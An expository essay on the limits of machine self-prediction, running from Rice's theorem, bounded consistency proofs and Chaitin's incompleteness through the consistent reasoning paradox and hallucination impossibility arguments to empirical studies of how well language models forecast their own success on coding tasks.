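No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. To prove this, suppose a program R could. Let p be a program that has the property and q a program that lacks it. We can write a program that obtains its own code, runs R on it, and behaves like q if R outputs "yes" and like p if R outputs "no". R is wrong about this program, just as F was wrong about C.

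Like Turing's result, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular chess program ever makes an illegal move. It also doesn't cover a program's length or the number of steps it takes, because two programs can give the same results and differ in both.

Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to predict. If every loop in a program has the form "repeat this k times", with k fixed before the loop starts, the program always halts. A checker can recognise this form from the program's text alone, and a machine whose program has this form can run the checker on its own code.

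### Can a program tell whether another is conscious?

Hertel (2025), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, shows that Rice's theorem does not rule out a program that decides from code whether another program is conscious. He assumes that some computations produce consciousness, that simple ones such as spreadsheets do not, and that a simulation of a conscious computation is also conscious.

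One program could ignore its input, go through a conscious computation and output "yes". Another could output "yes" at once. They would give the same results, but only the first would be conscious, so Rice's second condition fails. On this view, consciousness depends on the steps of a computation and not just on its results.

The halting problem doesn't settle the question directly either. Suppose we build a program that runs p and, if p halts, goes through a conscious computation. Applying a consciousness detector to this program wouldn't necessarily tell us whether p halts, because p might itself be conscious while running forever. The detector would then correctly output "yes" although p never halts.

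Hertel proves that a consciousness detector that is never conscious can't always be right. He uses a program that runs the detector on the program's own code, stops if the detector outputs "yes" and goes through a conscious computation if it outputs "no", so either answer is wrong. If the detector were conscious, running it would make the whole program conscious, and "yes" could be correct. He conjectures that conscious detectors can't always be right either, but has not proved it.

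If we also assume that trying numbers in an equation is never conscious, it seems to follow that no program, conscious or not, can infallibly detect whether a program is conscious. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Suppose a program tries whole numbers in such an equation and runs a conscious computation if it finds a solution. Under the assumption, this program is conscious exactly if the equation has a solution. An infallible detector could then be used to decide which equations have solutions, which is impossible. Anyone who thinks spreadsheets are not conscious has little reason to reject the assumption.

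Even this would show only that no detector is right about all programs. We might still be able to tell whether a particular program is conscious. But if consciousness depends on the physical hardware, as integrated information theory holds, we couldn't tell from the code alone.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the halting problem is irrelevant to them.

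Suppose a computer receives no input while it runs and has b bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step. It has at most 2^b states, and each state determines the next. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever. If it hasn't halted after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never halt.

A machine with three bits of memory has eight states, which we can number from 0 to 7. Suppose it adds 3 at each step, subtracts 8 if the result is above 7, and halts when it reaches 7. Starting from 0, it goes through 3, 6, 1 and 4, then reaches 7 and halts. If it adds 2 instead, it goes through 2, 4 and 6 and returns to 0, so it never halts.

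The number of possible states doubles with each added bit of memory. With 64 bits, a check running at a billion steps a second could take about 585 years. One kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has about 10^2466 possible states, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Even with enough time, the machine can't carry out this check on itself. Checking a machine with b bits of memory takes b bits to store the simulated state and about b more to count up to 2^b steps, so a machine can check only machines with less than half its memory. A machine can easily store a copy of its own code if the code is short, but the check needs a copy of the memory's entire changing contents, which would leave no room for anything else.

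Cleverer methods may use less memory on particular programs, but the argument from C applies to them too. If a forecaster fits into the computer with a little room to spare, we can build a version of C from it that also fits, and the forecaster is wrong about that version. So a forecaster that is right about every program the computer can hold needs practically all of the computer's memory, or more.

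Lloyd says that a thermostat with two states is fully predictable, and contrasts it with a phone's operating system, which can simulate any computer as long as one can keep adding memory. A phone with fixed memory is also a finite machine, but with vastly more states. It receives messages and touches, so a complete forecast would have to cover every possible sequence of inputs.

### The cost of a forecast

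A program can always decide whether p halts on x within n steps by running p for n steps. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) similarly notes that once Lloyd's deciders have a time limit, a program can predict all their decisions. The difficulty is making each prediction faster than the decider makes the decision.

Suppose F answers all questions about the first million steps of a program, and never takes more than 900,000 steps to do so. We write a version of C that obtains its own code and uses F to find out whether it will halt within a million steps. If F outputs "yes", the program loops forever, so F is wrong. If F outputs "no", the program halts. Assuming its work besides running F takes 500 steps, it halts by step 900,500, so F is wrong again.

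By the same argument, no forecaster that always finishes with enough steps to spare can always be right. A method that is right about the first n steps of every program must therefore sometimes take about n steps itself. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot.

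Lloyd applies Hartmanis and Stearns's method to deciders that must answer within a time T, where failing to answer in time counts as no. The argument uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each decider's code. The diagonal holds each decider's answer when given its own code. If a program could work out any entry in the table within time T, it could also give the reverse of each diagonal answer in time, so it would be a decider with its own row. But given its own code, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Working out an entry must therefore sometimes take longer than T. According to Hartmanis and Stearns, producing the reversed answers takes time of order T² at most.

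Hertel finds a similar limit for detecting consciousness within n steps. If scientists knew the laws of consciousness and could simulate them, a detector that simulated all n steps would work. But an unconscious detector that has to finish slightly sooner can't always be right.

Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision-making is less efficient than simply making the decision. This is true of a method that must work for every decision, but individual computations often have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes at least a million steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in a few steps. A forecaster can contain any number of such shortcuts, but it will still fail on some programs.

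Forecasting also becomes easier if some errors are allowed. Any method must fail on some share of cases, but better methods can reduce that share. Lloyd cites work showing that, in a certain sense, few short programs run for a very long time and then halt. A machine can therefore learn from experience that if a task it usually finishes in ten seconds is still running after an hour, something has probably gone wrong. Language models that forecast whether they will answer a question correctly need only this fallible kind of self-prediction.

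### Ruling out short contradictions

A time limit also changes what a system can prove about its own consistency. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it proves Con(T, n) for each n, because it can check every candidate proof. But Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

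Much shorter proofs are possible. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound in 1979 on the length of T's proofs of Con(T, n), and asked whether their length can be kept to at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Pudlák later showed that it can for many systems, including Peano arithmetic (PA) and ordinary set theory.

Friedman's lower bound is n^ε, where ε is a positive number that depends on T. If ε were 1/2, a proof that T has no contradiction within a million symbols would need at least 1,000 symbols. The argument uses a limited version of Gödel's sentence, "This sentence has no proof in T with at most n symbols". Unlike Gödel's sentence, it has a proof in T, but only one longer than n symbols. It follows in T from Con(T, n) in relatively few steps, so a proof of Con(T, n) can't be too short either.

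The upper bound relies on the same limited definitions of truth as Artemov's selector. The selector produces a separate proof for each derivation, whereas here one proof covers all the derivations up to the limit, and the hard part is keeping that proof short.

| Statement | Where the proof takes place | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Con(T, n) | In T, checking every candidate | Exponential in n |
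| Con(T, n) | In T, by the shortest proof | At least n^ε, and at most a polynomial in n for many systems |
| Con(T, n), where T has finitely many axioms | In T, with a rule for naming an object known to exist | At least of order n/(log n)², and at most proportional to n |
| Con(T, n) | In a system that proves Con(T) | About log n |
| Con(T + Con(T), n) | In T | Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial is enough |

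A machine that reasons in PA can thus prove "I cannot reach a contradiction within n symbols" without searching through every possible proof. The proof doesn't give the machine independent evidence that PA is consistent. As Pudlák remarks, a consistency proof is useless if we had no prior reason to believe that the theory it comes from is consistent.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who doubts PA and trusts only a weaker system. If the expected lower bounds hold, any proof that convinces her will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might reasonably keep looking for longer contradictions.

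The bottom row of the table matters for a machine that is about to add Con(T) to its axioms. The machine can give short proofs that its present system is consistent up to any given limit, but probably can't do the same for the stronger system. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) draws the same contrast between a theory's own bounded consistency and that of the next theory. Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would be a major result because it would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that there are problems whose solutions a program can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

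PA has short proofs that some stronger systems contain no contradiction up to a given length. Freund and Pakhomov study a weaker "slow" consistency statement, which amounts to the consistency of PA when its axioms are listed extremely slowly. PA cannot prove this statement. But PA can prove, with proofs of length polynomial in n, that adding the statement to PA produces no contradiction within n symbols.

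*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) examines which kinds of axiom make such proofs long. It conjectures that the proofs grow exponentially when one adds true axioms stating that sufficiently long strings are random. A string is random in this sense if no program much shorter than the string can print it. An older theorem shows how little a system can prove about this kind of randomness.

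### Proving that a string is complex

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

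In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that a consistent system T with enough arithmetic has a limit L such that T never proves of any string that its complexity is greater than L. Suppose a program searches the theorems of T for one of the form "the complexity of w is greater than 11,000" and prints the first such w it finds. Suppose also that the program takes 10,000 bits, plus 14 bits to write the number 11,000. If it found such a theorem, the complexity of w would be at most 10,014. T could verify the run and prove this bound, which would contradict the theorem. A consistent T therefore proves no such theorem. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can compute a suitable limit from a description of T.

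If someone tosses a coin 20,000 times and records the results, the chance that the string has a complexity of 11,000 bits or less is below 1 in 2^8999. A machine can be practically certain that the string is more complex than that, but it can't prove it. The same limit applies to the machine's own code. If that code is 50,000 bits long, the machine may find a way to compress it, but it can never prove that compressing it to 11,000 bits or fewer is impossible.

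Chaitin drew a more general lesson, that a set of axioms can't yield theorems much more complex than itself. He compared this to trying to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's 1998 objection that this comparison confuses the complexity of the axioms as text with the complexity that a theorem ascribes to some string. If we measure the theorems as text too, the principle is false. PA has a short description, yet it proves "w = w" for every number w, including numbers with a million random digits.

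According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Raatikainen mainly argues that the limit L depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. For any given T, one can choose a language that makes L zero. In this language, the empty program, which has no bits, searches T for a proof that some string has complexity greater than zero, then prints that string. Every other program is a 1 followed by a program in an ordinary language. If T proved that some string has complexity greater than zero, the empty program would print the first such string it found. That string would then have complexity zero, so T would be inconsistent. This construction works for both very weak and very strong systems, so L does not measure a system's power.

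The logician Torkel Franzén also criticised Chaitin's interpretation in his 2005 book on the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem. A system can become far more complex without proving anything more about arithmetic. If we add a new symbol R to PA, toss a coin for each of the first million numbers, and add an axiom stating whether that number is R, a program that lists the new system's theorems needs roughly a million bits. But the system proves nothing new about addition and multiplication, and it can't prove a higher complexity for any string than PA can. Set theory has a much shorter description, yet it proves that PA is consistent.

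In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen showed that a version of Chaitin's principle holds under a different measure of complexity. They also proved that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable in a given system tends to zero as n grows. This second result concerns sentences picked at random from those of a given length, so we can infer little from it about the questions a machine is likely to face.

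## When a machine that is never wrong must answer "I don't know"

A forecaster that has to output "left" or "right" for every robot will be wrong about the robot that does the opposite of what it predicts. It can avoid this error if it is also allowed to output "I don't know". In an August 2024 preprint, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues argue that a machine needs this option even for some simple problems in arithmetic. They call the result the consistent reasoning paradox and divide it into five parts.

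### Two treatments and one dose

Suppose a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, in as little time as possible. Treatment 1 delivers 1/10 per second and treatment 2 delivers 1/2 per second. Treatment 1 alone takes 10 seconds, treatment 2 alone takes 2 seconds, and any mixture takes something in between, so the best plan is to use only treatment 2. With rates a₁ and a₂ and durations x₁ and x₂, the general task is to

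minimise x₁ + x₂, where a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and neither duration is negative.

An answer counts as right if it is within 1/10 of a best plan. If both rates are 1/2, every way of dividing 2 seconds between the treatments is a best plan.

The task becomes harder when the rates are given as programs. Following Turing, we say a program describes a number if, for every n, it outputs a fraction within 2^(−n) of that number. Many programs describe the same number, and two dosage questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same rates. Bastounis and colleagues say a machine reasons consistently if it always answers and, whenever it answers one question correctly, it also answers every equivalent question correctly.

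No program can always tell whether two programs describe the same number. For example, a program can output 1/2 while it searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and describe a very slightly larger number if it finds one. But the dosage question may be easy even when we can't tell whether the rates are equal. If this program describes a₁, and a₂ is 1/2, "use only treatment 1" is right whether or not a counterexample exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that solving their problems is strictly easier than working out which numbers the programs describe.

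### A question that defeats a given machine

The difficulty arises when either treatment may turn out to be slightly slower. Suppose a machine M always answers with a plan. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a pair of programs that describe the rates and can use their own codes. For each n, they do the following:

1. Run M for n steps on the dosage question that these two programs pose.
2. If M has not answered yet, output 1/2 for both rates.
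3. If M answered at step t and its plan gives treatment 1 at least one second, output 1/2 − 2^(−t) for treatment 1 and 1/2 for treatment 2.
4. If M answered at step t with any other plan, output 1/2 for treatment 1 and 1/2 − 2^(−t) for treatment 2.

The programs describe definite rates, because the early outputs of 1/2 are close enough to the final value to count as approximations. If M assigns treatment 1 a second or more, treatment 1 is the slower one and the best plan doesn't use it. If M assigns it less than a second, the best plan uses it for 2 seconds. In both cases M is wrong by at least a second.

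If M never answered, both rates would be exactly 1/2, and every way of dividing 2 seconds would be right. So a machine that is never wrong can't answer this question, even though "use only treatment 1" is a correct answer if it doesn't.

Bastounis and colleagues use a similar construction. The rates stay equal until a certain program halts, and its output then determines which treatment is slower. They show that every machine that always answers is wrong about infinitely many questions, even with unlimited time and memory.

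The paradox is that another machine can solve all the same problems if we fix one wording for each. In the collections Bastounis and colleagues use, only one problem has equal rates. The machine can store the chosen wording of that problem with an answer. For any other question, it computes both rates more and more precisely until it can determine which is larger. Given a new wording of the problem with equal rates, it would run forever without giving a wrong answer. It can't store all the wordings, because there are infinitely many and no program can list them all without including wordings of other problems.

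The question that M gets wrong contains M's program, because the rates depend on what M does. If the programs are in MATLAB, a language for numerical work, the question needs at most 3,300 more characters than M's program. Adding a number of up to 12 digits gives a trillion different questions that M gets wrong.

### Checking and explaining the answers

No second program can always tell whether M's plan is right, because we could use such a checker to build a machine that is always right, which is impossible. The machine would run M and return its plan if the checker approved it. If the checker rejected the plan, the rates would have to be different, because any plan M could plausibly give is right when they are equal. The machine could then compute the rates until it determined which was larger.

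Giving the checker a correct plan doesn't help. If M recommends treatment 1 and the correct plan uses treatment 2, M is wrong unless the rates are equal, in which case both plans are right.

Tossing coins doesn't help either. Suppose a checker that tosses coins gives the right verdict on every question with probability above 1/2. A program without coins could then try all possible toss sequences of increasing length until those leading to one verdict had a total probability above 1/2. That verdict would be right, so the program would be a perfect checker, which is impossible.

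A machine may also be right without being able to prove it. This can happen when a search through all the proofs of ordinary set theory replaces M. If the search finds a proof that some plan is right for these very rates, the treatment favoured by that plan becomes slower. Otherwise the rates stay equal. If set theory proved a plan right, it would also prove the plan wrong, because the calculation can be checked within set theory. So if set theory is consistent, it contains no such proof, and the rates are equal. "Use only treatment 1" is then right, but set theory can't prove it. Bastounis and colleagues assume slightly more than consistency, which ensures that set theory can't prove the right answer wrong either.

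### Giving up

A machine that answers every question with "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless. Bastounis and colleagues describe a better one, which takes a question and a time limit in minutes. For simplicity, we can limit the precision n instead. The machine computes each rate to within 2^(−n). If the two results differ by more than 2 × 2^(−n), the calculation proves which treatment is faster. Otherwise the machine answers "I don't know".

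For rates of 1/10 and 1/2, n = 3 is enough. Each result is then off by at most 1/8, so if the programs output 0.1 and 0.5, the first rate is at most 0.225 and the second is at least 0.375. The table shows the answers for three questions, assuming the programs output the exact rates.

| Rates | n = 3 | n = 33 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/2 | "Use only treatment 2" | "Use only treatment 2" | "Use only treatment 2" |
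| 1/2 − 2^(−30) and 1/2 | "I don't know" | "Use only treatment 2" | "Use only treatment 2" |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

If the rates are equal, the machine will never answer the question, however long we let it run. But at n = 1,000 it can't rule out that a difference will appear at n = 1,001.

The "I don't know" function of such a machine records which questions it will eventually answer. For a question q,

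- d(q) = 1 if the machine answers q when the limit is high enough;
- d(q) = 0 if it says "I don't know" at every limit.

A program can list the questions for which d(q) = 1 by trying all questions with higher and higher limits. But no program can compute d(q) for every question. If one could, a machine could use it to answer every dosage question correctly. When d(q) = 1, the machine would raise the limit until the answer appeared. When d(q) = 0, the rates are equal, so it would recommend treatment 1. We already know that no machine can answer every dosage question correctly. So however long a machine has worked on a question without answering it, it has no general way to determine whether it ever will.

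The machine can therefore only approach d from below, starting at 0 for each question and switching to 1 if it finds an answer. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy machine has to try to answer, then give up if it has not succeeded within a set time. "I don't know" then means only that a limited search has failed, not that no search could succeed.

The argument assumes that the machine should eventually answer every question that has a single right answer. A machine that always stops at n = 40 doesn't need an adjustable limit, and a program can work out exactly which questions that machine will answer with "I don't know". But the machine could have answered some of those questions with more time.

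### From the theorem to real machines

The tolerance of 1/10 applies to the two durations, not to the total time. Suppose M answers after only 30 steps. The treatment it favours then has a rate of 1/2 − 2^(−30), and using it alone takes less than four billionths of a second longer than the best plan. Real programs take far more steps, so the extra time would be even smaller. If we asked only for a plan whose total time is within a tenth of a second of the shortest, a machine could always answer by computing the rates closely enough and choosing the treatment that looked faster.

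The length of the question also matters. A language model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 billion bytes, so a question that contained the model would be about 200 billion characters long. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the question needs only the part of the program that does arithmetic, but it is hard to see how anyone would cut that part out of a neural network. (The question could be much shorter if the machine can open the file that holds its own program.)

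They also argue that a machine as intelligent as a person must accept questions of any length, because someone with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 000...01 however many zeros it had. But finding the last digit is much easier than working out what a huge program does. At 1,000 characters a minute, just reading 200 billion characters would take about 380 years.

I also doubt their claim that human-like intelligence requires consistent reasoning in their sense. If Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, people will say that Lisa is taller no matter how you word the question. But nobody can answer every dosage question in which programs describe the rates, so a machine can match people without being able to answer them all.

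Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checker can guarantee a probability above 1/2 of being right on every question. They describe this as meaning that a machine cannot be "almost sure", and is either certain or no better than a coin toss. But a machine can still be almost sure about the questions people actually ask. If someone picks two rates at random between 0 and 1, the chance that they differ by less than 2^(−40) is below two in a trillion. A machine that looks for differences of at least that size, and guesses if it finds none, will almost always be right. Turing likewise said that Gödel's and related theorems restrict a machine that we expect never to be wrong.

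Bastounis and colleagues also tried dosage questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and each chatbot got one question right and another wrong. These few examples are weak evidence that the paradox affects chatbots in practice, because the models, which were from 2024, could have failed for many other reasons.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the paradox to argue that tests of language models should give credit for abstention, but acknowledges that current models do not strictly belong to the class of machines the theorem covers. The essay also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from the practical kind, where a model abstains because its confidence is below some threshold. The practical case for abstention doesn't depend on the paradox, because a confidence threshold can reduce errors without any proof about the question, though it doesn't guarantee that the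 remaining answers are right.

### Truths that a model cannot learn

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Bastounis and colleagues note that if a chatbot must always say whether a given program halts, the halting problem already makes some errors inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broader claim that no language model can avoid hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver.

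"Hallucination is Inevitable" treats a model as a program that always answers, and the truth as a computable function f that gives the one correct answer to every question. The model learns from examples of f. By the paper's definition, it hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues list all the models in some large class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They define f so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, they choose f's answer to each sₙ to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hₙ. Each model is then wrong about every question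 from some point on.

This f has little to do with what is true, because it was constructed only to contradict the models. If we fix a computable truth first, some program gives exactly the right answers. Xu and colleagues show that for every model there is a possible truth it would fail to learn, but not that every model fails to learn the truths we care about. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this doesn't follow if the real world contains no function designed to contradict the model.

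The theorem does show that no method can learn every computable function from examples. If a model has seen only that f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 6, then f(4) may be 8 or anything else. Abstaining helps little here for the same reason. Xu and colleagues let a model answer "I don't know" to any number of questions, but unless it abstains on every question outside its training data, some possible f makes one of its answers wrong. In the dosage example, by contrast, the question itself determines the right answer, and a machine can often prove what it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply if the model gets information about f in another way, such as from a database.

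They also name specific tasks that are too slow for models with limited computing time. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 30 means over a billion strings. This limit doesn't depend on an invented truth, and a model can easily get around it by saying the list is too long.

Later papers repeat the diagonal argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) calls the invented truth a "nemesis" and shows that each model fails on at least one question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the argument assumes a truth that can be defined outside the list of models.

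We can't tell from these results how often a model will be wrong. For any way of picking questions at random, there is a length such that the chance of picking a longer question is less than one in a million. A model that is wrong only about these longer questions can be wrong about infinitely many of them and still almost never be wrong in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes that paper as showing that hallucinations become negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

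Karpowicz also describes a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that does concern how often errors occur. If a model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities of its statements match those in its training data, it must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in those data. A model that has learned to abstain about such facts is no longer calibrated in this sense, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

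### Appeals to Gödel

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, argues directly from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that hallucination is unavoidable. It states that any sufficiently complex system contains undecidable statements, and that no model can answer these correctly from fixed rules. But a sound system of arithmetic never asserts anything false, even though it is incomplete, so the survey's conclusion follows only if we also assume that the model must answer every question.

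The draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) claims that no finite system can by itself produce the theorem that states its own limits. Peano arithmetic is a counterexample, since it proves that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Buono also treats provability as something a program can decide, when in general a program can only list the provable sentences.

Karpowicz is more careful and offers comparisons with Gödel only as speculation, not as part of the proofs. The theorems concern how a model combines the partial knowledge of its components. Ideally, the combined answer would

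- report the components' knowledge truthfully,
- show no more confidence than they supplied,
- use every relevant component, and
- be the best answer that their knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves, for three mathematical models of this process, that under certain conditions no method of combination achieves all of this. In one model, the conflict arises when all the components compete to supply a fact they share. In another, it arises when they assign different probabilities to the word that comes next. The results don't show how common these situations are. When they occur, the combined answer is more confident than its components justify, though it may still be true. The amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the language model into components.

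Abstaining can prevent a false answer, but Karpowicz counts the loss of useful information as a drawback. In one example, someone asks a model how negotiations between two countries ended. The model has information that they were holding talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. If it answers only that it has no information about the outcome, it leaves out the rest. It could instead answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know how the talks ended. That answer is true and uses the information the model has. The only drawback Karpowicz mentions is that people may find it "irritating and unsatisfying" compared with an invented outcome.

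## How well language models judge their own limits

In Karpowicz's example, a model answers that two countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome. To give that answer, the model has to detect where its information stops. The theorems don't establish how often real models do this, partly because most apply to a different kind of machine.

### How a language model differs from an ideal machine

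A language model is a neural network, a long calculation using billions of numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Such a model isn't a list of theorems. It chooses tokens partly at random, so it may answer "yes" to a question and "no" when someone repeats it, and it doesn't assert everything that follows from its answers. It also has no built-in access to its weights. Kleene's theorem lets a programmer write a program that obtains its own code, but nothing in a language model's calculation copies the weights into the text. Even if the model can open the file that holds them, the file is far too long to read at once.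 Anything it says about itself has to come from its training, the text it is processing, or its activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation.

Gödel's second theorem has little bearing on a language model, because a language model is neither consistent nor closed under logical deduction. The results of Turing and Rice do apply, because they cover every program, including a language model with tools. The argument about self-defeating forecasts also applies. If someone asks a model "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and accepts only "yes" or "no", either answer is wrong, as with McCullough's buttons.

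Few questions that people ask are beyond a model's computing power. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem on hallucination doesn't account for errors on easier problems, and offers little insight into how likely hallucinations are. Only tests can show how well models judge their own answers to problems within their computing power.

### Three measures and an example

A model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right after giving it, or predict whether it will succeed before trying. For long tasks, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a prediction made partway through should be about whether the whole attempt will succeed, because several actions may be acceptable at any step.

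Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of ten tasks. It gives 90 per cent for five of them and solves three, and it gives 70 per cent for the other five and solves one.

- Its average forecast is 80 per cent and it solves 40 per cent, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.
- Its forecasts are 30 points too high in one group and 50 in the other. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is 0.40. This is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.
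- To see whether it can tell the tasks apart, pick one solved and one failed task at random. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in 12 of them, and the forecasts are equal in 10. Counting ties as half gives 17/24, or about 0.71. Statisticians call this number the AUROC. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

A model can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. A model that forecast 40 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated here, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Anyone with the first model's record could correct its calibration by replacing its forecasts of 90 per cent with 60 and those of 70 with 20. The AUROC would stay at 0.71, because the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

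### Forecasting one's own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. These estimates rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and found that sufficiently large models had some grasp of how much they knew.

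Predicting whether one can finish a piece of work is harder than predicting whether one can answer a quiz question. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using GPT and Claude models in all three experiments and Llama models in the first two.

In the first, each model read 1,140 Python programming tasks and estimated the probability that it would solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident forecast would have very serious consequences. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no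 such trend.

The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Half the tasks were within its abilities, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50 per cent.

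Still, the models' decisions were fairly rational given their forecasts. Each accepted contracts when its forecast exceeded a reasonably steady threshold, so Barkan and colleagues blame the forecasts, not the decisions, for the poor results. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling the tasks apart.

This experiment provides limited evidence about self-knowledge because the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models in their original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore have forecast perfectly by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

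In the third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software, using up to 70 tool calls per task, and forecast their chance of success again after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than after the first call at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

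### Newer models

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 harder software repairs. A second copy of the model made the forecast, either with only the task and the existing code or with the proposed repair as well. This copy could read files but not run anything.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the repair | AUROC before | AUROC after |
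|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After seeing the repair, all three copies were slightly worse at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. With only 100 tasks, these differences may be chance, but a plausible-looking repair could well distract a reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a copy gave a 45 per cent chance of success because the repair depended on an exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy repair, a copy of the same model gave 82 per cent, and the repair failed.

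Growing doubt didn't reliably predict failure either. When a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 assessed unfinished attempts, its average forecast of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, below the true success rate. The forecasts fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed than on those that failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its forecast reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, this lowered the forecasts by about the same amount on successes and failures, so it did not help separate the two. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts, like the one in the worked example, reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the forecasts fell more on failures, as they should, but this difference too could be due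 to chance.

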